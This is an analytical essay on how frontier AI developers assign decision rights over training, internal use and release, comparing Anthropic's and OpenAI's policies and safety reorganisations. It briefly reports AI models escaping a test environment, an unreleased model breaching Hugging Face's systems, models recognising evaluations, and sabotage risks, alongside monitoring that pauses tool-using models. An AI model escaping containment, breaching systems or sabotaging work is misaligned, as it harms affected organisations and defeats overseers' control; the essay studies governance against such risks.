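# How AI developers can connect safety, capability and commercial teams in one internal accountability account

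## What does one internal accountability account have to connect?

An internal accountability account would combine reports from an AI developer's safety, capability and commercial teams into one record of how the company reached its major choices about a model. Staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fall roughly into these three groups. Safety teams assess a model's dangers and build or test protections against them. They include security staff and people who work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Capability teams do the research and engineering to train models and improve what they can do. Commercial teams, which cover product, sales, partnerships and finance, earn revenue from the models. Each group reports on the same model in its own terms, often to a different executive.

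In an invented case, a developer plans to launch a model on the first of the month. Ten days before launch, its safety testers finish a trial of whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Beginners who used the model did somewhat better than those who did not, but the trial was small and the testers cannot tell whether the difference is real. The sales team has signed a contract to give a large customer access from launch day.

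The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices seeking such weapons.

### What each function knows

The testers know how weak the trial was because they know how many people took part, what other help those people had, and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe this last problem as increasingly common. In the invented company, the testers report to a head of safety who values findings that are thorough and on time, but it is hard to achieve both ten days before a launch.

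The capability team knows the model's recent history. A late round of training may have changed the model after the trial began, in which case the trial tested a version nobody will ship. This team reports to a head of research and gets credit for raising scores on standard tests. The sales team reports to a commercial chief and works towards a revenue target. It knows what a late start would cost under the contract, and whether the customer would take the model with its advanced biology answers switched off. That last fact might settle the question, but the sales team has not seen the trial, and the testers have no reason to read the contract.

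In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use the term "structural secrecy" for the way ordinary division of labour and hierarchical reporting can keep safety information from the people with authority to act on it, without anyone hiding it. They take the idea from research on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and argue that safety teams, product teams and leadership at AI companies already work with different incentives and different information. They have little evidence from inside those companies, mainly the public departures of safety researchers. The accidents they study show how such failures happen but, as they concede, not how often.

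Incentives widen the gap when some work is easier to measure than other work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can easily measure. In the model, higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) page on contract theory gives the example of teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect creativity because it is harder to score. At an AI developer, benchmark gains and signed revenue are easier to count than disasters that did not happen.

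Holmström and Milgrom also treat job design, the grouping of tasks into jobs, as a way to control incentives. This is a fair reason for a separate safety function, since a tester with no revenue target doesn't have to weigh a sale against the test. Their model is general theory and includes no data from AI companies. But if it applies to them, the split that protects testers' attention also creates the separate reporting chains that worry Barkett and colleagues. An accountability account is meant to bring together information from these jobs while keeping the jobs separate.

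It also matters whether those who want to launch or those who want to wait have to prove their case. The night before *Challenger* flew, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching because cold weather might make the rocket boosters' seals fail. By then, according to Barkett and colleagues, schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so anyone who wanted to wait had to show that the launch was unsafe. A developer has to decide where that burden lies when a danger test gives an unclear result. The weapons trial blocks a launch if the developer requires evidence of safety, but changes nothing if it requires evidence of danger before delaying. A fixed date and a signed contract favour going ahead even if nobody argues for it. So does competition, because a company that delays for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

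### Where decisions fall in a model's life

The launch comes late in a long series of choices. Bengio and colleagues divide development into stages, which overlap in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists the go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse: approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening oversight of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The table below places these and some related choices along a simplified version of the stages.

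| Stage | What happens | Decisions that fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Teams collect and filter data and plan the training run | Whether to commit the computing power; what dangerous material to leave out |
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns from very large datasets over weeks or months | Whether to continue, scale up or stop |
| Post-training | Teams refine the model, alternating further training with tests | Which tests to run; what result counts as good enough |
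| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | Who gets access, to which systems, under what monitoring |
| Public release | Customers or the public get access | Whether to release, to whom, with which protections |
| After release | Teams watch how people use the model and update it | Whether to restrict, repair or withdraw it |

Decisions made early in a model's development affect later ones. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge of biological threats, so a data team's choices may determine the results of a weapons-risk test months later. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want a record of the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents its staff classed as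 minor. A company can also delay training itself. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security.

Internal deployment is the stage that most easily escapes notice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Its risks differ from those of public release. Staff often work with fewer restrictions, sometimes using "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let the model write to experimental code or start training runs. There are no customers to complain or outside researchers to probe the system. Developers also keep adjusting an internal model and connecting it to other systems, so, as Kwon and Casper point out, there is no natural checkpoint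 like a product launch.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the internal use of AI, argues that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first. It also found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly cover internal use. In the invented case, staff may have worked with the model for weeks before the weapons trial ended. If so, whoever allowed it made a deployment decision, even if no one recorded it.

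### The terms of the decision

A decision right is recognised authority to approve, block or stop something. According to the Nobel Prize page, organisations need such rights because a contract cannot foresee every event, so it has to specify who decides when the parties disagree. A head of safety has a decision right if they can hold the launch until a second trial finishes, but not if they can only send a memo urging delay.

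A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to go ahead. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea. All twelve policies included some commitment on accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

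Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger protections. One policy that METR quotes sets the threshold at significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens, or security controls against theft of the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, such as the chance that a determined user gets around the filter.

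The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer examines the model more closely, may add safeguards, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. That judgement depends on the baseline against which the developer measures risk. It can use a fixed past date, which is consistent but puts it at a disadvantage if rivals are laxer. Or it can count only the risk its model adds to that already posed by existing models and tools, but then small additions from many companies may build up into a large one. Two executives could read the same trial and disagree only because they assumed different baselines.

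A release gate is a point where work cannot continue until a named person or body approves. A launch meeting that includes a safety presentation but has no power to halt the launch is not a release gate.

### Doing, advising and answering

Companies easily blur the roles of doing the work, advising on it and answering for the result. Pistillo and colleagues draw a related distinction between carrying out AI research, reviewing it and authorising the next step. They report that AI agents now carry out most of the research and do a growing share of the review, while people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They expect that companies may soon begin handing those decisions to AI agents too. A record that names only "the review process" would not show whether a company had done so.

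The consultancy Bain & Company makes similar distinctions in a general business tool. Some people give input to a recommendation, others must agree to it, one person decides, and others carry out the decision. Bain advises companies to use the "agree" role sparingly, because it undermines speed and authority, and to keep it for extraordinary matters such as legal ones. A possible biological weapons risk is surely extraordinary in that sense, so it matters a great deal whether the testers in the invented case give input or must agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that recommending a stop or requesting a delay does not count as being able to say no. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)*, which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, makes the compatible argument that safety work changes a system only if the authority, incentives and decision structures around it allow it to. Testers who only give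 input can therefore do excellent work without changing the outcome.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this definition, the tester is accountable for the quality of the trial, and the executive is accountable for the decision to launch based on its results. The forum might be a board or, in the Three Lines model, the independent auditors, who are separate from both the people who own a risk and the people who challenge those owners.

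### A working definition

An accountability account is a single record of a major decision about a model. It connects the evidence, advice and objections to the decision itself, who made it, its conditions and any later checks. This is a working term, not an established standard. Most general risk-management standards include recording and reporting, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves both out of its survey to keep it manageable.

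The account has to answer these questions:

- What did the company know, and how uncertain was it?
- Who advised what?
- Who objected, and what reply did they get?
- Who decided?
- On what conditions? The launch might go ahead, say, with the biology answers switched off until a second trial reports.
- Who checked later whether the conditions held, and what did they find?

The evidence can stay in longer documents, such as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) or Anthropic's recurring Risk Reports, as long as the account links to them.

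The closest published match to such an account comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues. They would have a developer record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. All but the last should be recorded before anyone acts. If staff log an objection only after the decision, the record shows that somebody listened, but not that the objection could have changed anything. Barkett and colleagues add that objections should get a written answer and be escalated outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

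Even a complete record may achieve little. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that it provides only answerability, the duty to explain, and that accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those same processes. Outside checks are also weak. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

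Deciding how much to record is harder than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues' test, whether a wrong decision would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects, clearly covers the launch in the invented case. It is much less clear how to apply the test to an internal model that engineers change every day. For such a model, the company would have to decide in advance which changes require a new entry, such as giving the model access to another system or reducing monitoring.

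## Who has the final say on training, internal use and release?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer jointly approve the company's assessment of the risks from its models and the plans that depend on it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision after an internal group advises. Each company's board sits above these people, but it does not vote on most decisions beforehand and instead learns the result or may review it.

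Published policies describe formal authority, and daily practice may differ. The answers for these two companies are also weak evidence about who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or SpaceXAI, because that depends on each company's own documents. METR found that frontier safety policies share some elements but noted that each reflects a distinct approach to managing risk.

### Anthropic's two approvers

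Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments, and makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, handles reports of possible breaches, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

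In the invented case, nobody had read both the weapons trial and the customer's contract. An officer with these duties would have reason to read both. The officer may review the contract but cannot cancel it, so the officer could delay the launch only by refusing to approve the model itself.

The chief executive has a formal role in reviewing the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft with this feedback, and together make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. After approving a report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the ordinary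 shareholders and elects some of Anthropic's directors.

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two approvers, if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward. In such an analysis, Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models pose that risk anyway. Higher approval makes sense here because any company in a close race can make this argument, and it always favours the choice that also protects revenue.

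The clause depends on a judgement that marginal risk plays a "major" role, but Anthropic sets no test for this, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. One of the two people whose authority the clause limits therefore has a large say in whether it applies. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to request an external review of a Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026). These could help the Trust notice a questionable judgement, but neither lets it stop a launch.

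### If the two approvers disagree

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It requires approval from both, which suggests that either could block a Risk Report. But the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs, and the policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them or whether a refusal goes to the board. A chief executive who can replace the officer could get around a refusal without formally overruling it.

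The board might never hear of such a dispute, because the duty to inform the board and the Trust begins after both approvers have approved a report. They must pass on the internal feedback, but no provision requires them to include an objection that the officer raised and then dropped. An accountability account would need to record such objections, because they would show whether the second approval had any force. Anthropic could fix most of this by adding one sentence to the policy that requires any disagreement to go to the board with both positions in writing.

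Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. Each report covers the models in public use on a given date, up to 30 days before publication, so many of the decisions it explains are already in effect. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, but the policy does not extend the joint approval procedure for Risk Reports to these separate analyses. For a single launch, the clearest decision right is therefore the officer's duty to approve relevant decisions, though the policy does not define "relevant".

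The approvers also have more discretion than they once did. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, dropped that commitment, arguing that a cautious company acting alone might only let careless ones take the lead. Anthropic now explains in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. The decision depends much more on who the approvers are when they have to weigh risks against benefits than when they mainly have to check whether the company has met a fixed requirement. The gaps in the rules about the two approvers therefore matter more than they would have under the old policy.

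### OpenAI's advisers and its decider

OpenAI's second *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates advice from decisions more sharply. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, gives the advice. Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can also ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

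The capability thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented route to such harm. For a model at either level, staff compile a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

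The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to deploy. It can reject the recommendation or decide without the group taking part, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster".

The framework forbids OpenAI to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but leadership also makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Suppose the group reviewed the inconclusive weapons trial and recommended a second one. The procedure would allow the chief executive either to accept that advice and delay, or to judge the existing evidence good enough and launch on the first of the month.

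The group makes some decisions itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final determination when staff are unsure whether a model falls under the framework. These decisions could change an outcome, because a model that the group rules in has to go through the whole process. But they only determine what OpenAI examines, and leadership decides whether to release a model.

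Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI wants to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and short terms probably help with that. But a member who repeatedly advised against launches would need the goodwill of the person they had advised to keep their seat. The framework doesn't set how many members must come from the safety function. Under the framework, the group should make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which in a close case favours an added filter over a delay.

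### What the boards can do

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It can see the company's processes, review decisions and require reports from leadership. Where necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy does not explicitly give its board this power in ordinary cases, although a company's board can usually overrule its chief executive.

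Anthropic has the stronger rule on information because its board and Trust automatically receive every approved Risk Report, together with the internal criticism of it. OpenAI lets the committee ask for what it needs but does not require leadership to send it each decision, or to tell it when leadership has rejected the advisory group's advice. Directors can make little use of the power to reverse a launch if they learn of the disagreement afterwards. Combining Anthropic's automatic reporting with OpenAI's power to reverse a launch would be better than either rule alone, and would add little work, since both companies already produce the documents.

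In its early work, the committee examined how management reached its judgements. It carried out a 90-day review of safety and security processes, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations in five areas, including independent governance for safety and security. It also reviewed the criteria that the company had used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for launch, and the results of the safety evaluations.

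A second board has a role in Europe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it assigns oversight of the most serious risks, for EU purposes, to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited. It does not specify whether those directors could stop a release in Europe that leadership had approved. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

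The boards also differ in how much control they have over the policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes to leadership through the usual process. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore change the rules that govern their own decisions unless the board intervenes.

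### A framework behind its models

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, when the company had no model at the Critical level. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. In the meantime, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

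In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the first at that level. The designation means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

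OpenAI promised in August to develop its Preparedness Framework further, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026. It has instead announced its new safeguards in a series of posts.

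The August post shows how this weakens accountability. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter security requirements while other work stayed on hold. That was consistent with the halting rule if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and someone at OpenAI must have made that judgement. The post attributes the pause and the exceptions to "we". Under version 2, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, but the post does not report who made it or what the advisory group recommended. A two-week pause in frontier training is expensive, and it is good evidence that safety concerns can interrupt capability work at OpenAI, though it does not show that anyone in the safety function had the authority to order the pause.

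The later posts move the checks earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment, and then to external deployment. These reviews are release gates only if someone can refuse to let the model through.

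The November post gives the advisory group a weaker role than version 2 does. Under the post, determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, and the board's committee has oversight. Version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment that the framework covers. The looser wording could describe a sensible division of labour, in which a smaller team handles routine changes and the group handles hard cases. It could also mean that the group now sees less than it did. Until OpenAI writes the stage reviews into a new framework, the stricter wording of version 2 presumably still applies to covered deployments.

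### The two arrangements side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff compile reports on capabilities and safeguards; the Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk |
| Who recommends | No separate advisory body; staff feedback goes to the approvers | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a designee |
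| Who can overrule | No stated power in ordinary cases | The board |
| Who changes the policy | The board, in consultation with the Trust | Leadership, on the group's recommendation |
| Is internal deployment covered? | In part: models with significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks | In part: significant agents that substantially extend the capability frontier |

The companies also differ in how they handle decisions justified by rivals' behaviour. At Anthropic, this justification can add two more approvers. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than that developer. These conditions do not change who makes the decision at OpenAI.

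### Does anyone in the safety function hold a veto?

A person or body has a veto if its refusal alone is enough to stop a decision. OpenAI's advisory group clearly has no veto over release, so by Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard it cannot say no. The company's governance framework lists the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the framework, but that right does not let them block a launch.

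Anthropic's officer comes closer to having a veto because the policy requires the officer's approval, but that may not give the safety function a veto. The policy defines the post by its duties and does not require the officer to come from a safety team. It also guarantees that staff can complain to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. This precaution would be unnecessary if no executives could report to the officer, so the post may well go to a senior leader with other responsibilities. If that leader also ran research, Anthropic's second approval would come from the capability function.

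Safety staff at OpenAI can stop work on a smaller scale. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, an automated system watches models that use tools in training and evaluation. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is on those who want to continue, the reverse of the *Challenger* case. This power covers a running task and lasts as long as the alarm. OpenAI has no comparable default for a release, where leadership decides unresolved questions.

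There are serious arguments for keeping safety staff as advisers. With a single decider, everyone knows who is responsible for the result. If a safety chief could block any launch, the chief executive might stop thinking about danger and leave it to the safety chief, while colleagues pressed the safety chief to give way. Bain's advice to use the "agree" role sparingly also supports keeping safety staff as advisers. OpenAI's rule against filibusters addresses a real problem too, because a group that could hold up a release by never finishing its review would have a veto without having to defend it.

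However, a company could avoid the filibuster problem without limiting its safety reviewers to an advisory role. It could give them a fixed time to refuse, require written reasons and send each refusal to the board. The chief executive could still argue for the launch but would have to persuade the board. Anthropic already does something similar when marginal risk plays a major role in its argument, but the trigger is the company's own description of that argument rather than a safety reviewer's refusal.

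Advice can also restrain a decision-maker if ignoring it has consequences. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major deployments, the company also publishes its own reasons. It does not have to disclose when leadership overrides the group, so an employee could discover a rejected recommendation only by requesting the summary and comparing it with what the company then did. Outsiders would know only if someone told them. Automatically sending every rejection to the Safety and Security Committee would make the advisory role considerably stronger without changing who decides.

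METR describes accountability in a frontier safety policy as internal and external oversight mechanisms that encourage a company to carry out the policy properly. A company can have such mechanisms without giving anyone on its safety staff the power to stop training, internal use or release, so the terms these policies share can hide differences in who has that power.

### Who approves internal use?

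Decision rights are least clear for models that only the developer's own staff use. Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report if it determines that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Misalignment here means a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them. These models include, at least, any that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses such risks beyond those it has publicly analysed.

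These rules mostly operate after staff have begun using the model. If Anthropic deploys such a model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This is a useful check on judgement that few companies would volunteer for, but it does not block deployment. The officer's duty to approve relevant deployment decisions may cover internal deployment, since the policy uses "deploy" for both internal and external use, but the policy does not say so explicitly.

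OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model with High biological capability needs strong security controls, but OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. The newer governance framework is narrower, because OpenAI applies its assessment process to internal models "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

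In the invented case, staff at either company could probably have used the model for weeks before anyone resolved the question about biological weapons. Anthropic's test for internal models covers misalignment and automated research, and OpenAI doesn't require its misuse safeguards until outside users have access. This is defensible for biological misuse, because a few thousand vetted employees are much less likely to include someone who wants to build a weapon than millions of customers are. It is less defensible where staff use versions without refusals, or where an intruder could reach them. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further once AI can automate research, calling for developers to restrict the ability of every insider, up to the chief executive, to get around an internal usage policy. The company says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

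Withholding a model from customers offers little protection against harm that the model causes by its own actions. According to the Free Press Journal, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. Even a perfect release gate would not have prevented the breach, because the model had not reached that stage.

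Most of these rules depend on terms of degree, such as a "relevant" decision, a "significant" agent, a "substantial" increase or a "large-scale" deployment, so someone has to decide whether a model or a change to it is large enough to count. At OpenAI the advisory group decides ambiguous cases, and at Anthropic the officer who interprets the policy decides. For internal models, this may be the most important decision right that either of them holds, because a model ruled not covered gets no report and no further review. An accountability account should therefore include those rulings and the reasons for them.

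## Should safety staff work inside the research organisation or apart from it?

Safety staff learn more about a model when they work beside the people who train it, but they can judge it more freely when someone outside research controls their budget, pay and promotion. A company can get both benefits by putting the daily work inside research and keeping control of their careers and standards outside it. The evidence for such a split comes mostly from other industries, above all from the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. There is no good comparison of AI developers that organise safety work in different ways.

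### How the Three Lines model divides the work

Banks and most large listed companies organise risk work with the Three Lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product, including those who approve loans in a bank, and they are responsible for the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its judgements, but are still part of management. The third line is the internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board.

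The owners of a risk remain responsible for it even after specialists have challenged them. For example, if a loan goes bad, the lending staff answer for it even though the risk department reviewed it. The table below places some roles at AI developers in the first two lines.

| Role | Place in the model | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Team training a model | Owns the risk | Product and sales teams share the ownership, because they decide who uses the model |
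| Team building safeguards | Owns the risk, since it reduces the danger as part of making the product | It may also report on how well the safeguards work |
| Team evaluating dangerous abilities | Owns the risk if it tests on the training team's orders; challenges the owners if it chooses its own tests and reports separately | It depends on the training team for access to the model |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Challenges the owners | Its members are leaders from across the company, so some may own the risks they review |
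| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Challenges the owners | The officer also approves decisions, which makes the officer partly an owner |

The model fits worst where the same researchers build a safeguard and judge it. Suppose engineers at the invented company build a filter for dangerous biology questions and then report on its strength. Their report will be well informed because they know the filter better than anyone, but they will tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. The remedy is to have different people try to break the filter, which is difficult when few employees have the skill.

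According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the work of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's former head of safety systems, covered both model alignment and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. A person in that post helps to make the model safe and also oversees the tests of its safety.

Even in banking, the case for the model rests more on its popularity than on proof. Some studies suggest that internal audit helps, but no good study has tested whether the whole arrangement reduces risk. Critics often object that the challengers see only what the risk owners choose to show them. This applies strongly to AI developers, where the training team controls the AI model, the computing power and the training records.

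### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment and a vice president of research, and made her vice president of research and safety. In a memo to staff explaining the change, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Wired, quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Heidecke told staff at about the same time that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese.

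Safety was probably already part of the research organisation before July. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of reporting by The Information, describes an earlier change in which Altman, the chief executive, handed direct oversight of safety to Chen and of security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. According to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese also reports to Chen, so the July change seems to have put another manager between the head of safety systems and the chief research officer.

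Security's reporting line may deserve more attention than it has received. PYMNTS also cites a CNBC report that Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business in July. If security still reports to Brockman, he runs both some of OpenAI's most profitable products and the team that might need to delay them.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, telling the press that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The dispute is partly about a name, since both sides describe senior staff who each cover a different subject. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) raises a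 more useful objection, arguing that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. Under this arrangement, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group has to combine the separate findings on a model.

*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that several other safety leaders left OpenAI that summer. Their departures are weak evidence against the new structure, because people leave for many reasons and OpenAI lost product executives in the same year.

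### The case for working inside research

Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Early involvement gives them less disruptive options. A team that first sees a model ten days before launch can do little except approve it, restrict it or ask for a delay. If the team helps plan the training run, it can ask for different data or reserve time for a proper trial.

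Safety staff who work inside the research organisation also hear things that nobody would think to put in a report. In the invented case, a tester who sat with the training team would probably have heard about any late round of training the same day and restarted the weapons trial. A tester in another department might find out only after the launch, if at all. The delay matters more as release cycles shorten, because a separate department may still be reviewing one version when the researchers have moved on to the next.

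Working alongside researchers also gives safety staff technical credibility. Researchers are more likely to act on a warning from someone who has debugged the same training run, and the warning is more likely to be right. Safety staff who work apart for years can lose touch with how the company builds its models and ask for tests that no longer suit them.

### The case for working apart

The argument for separation begins with pay and promotion. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, rewards for easily measured work draw effort away from work that is harder to measure, and this applies to managers as well as their staff. A research executive whose success depends on better models has a reason to promote the tester who finishes quickly over the one who asks for another month. This can influence testing even if the executive intends no harm and gives no order, because both know that the executive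 writes the tester's appraisal.

Release schedules put more direct pressure on safety staff. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped a test environment. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. This supports making safety staff independent of the release schedule, but a separate department would not have been enough if it had reported to the same executives.

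According to The Next Web, critics of the July change argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. That argument needs some qualification, because OpenAI's safety staff had no veto over releases before July either. The greater loss may be that disagreements between safety and research no longer have to reach a more senior executive. When the two teams have separate heads, a dispute they cannot settle goes to an executive above both, who hears both positions. If one person leads both teams, that person can settle the dispute alone, and nobody more senior need learn of it. An accountability account would then show agreement where there had been a compromise.

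### What the *Columbia* inquiry found

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam.

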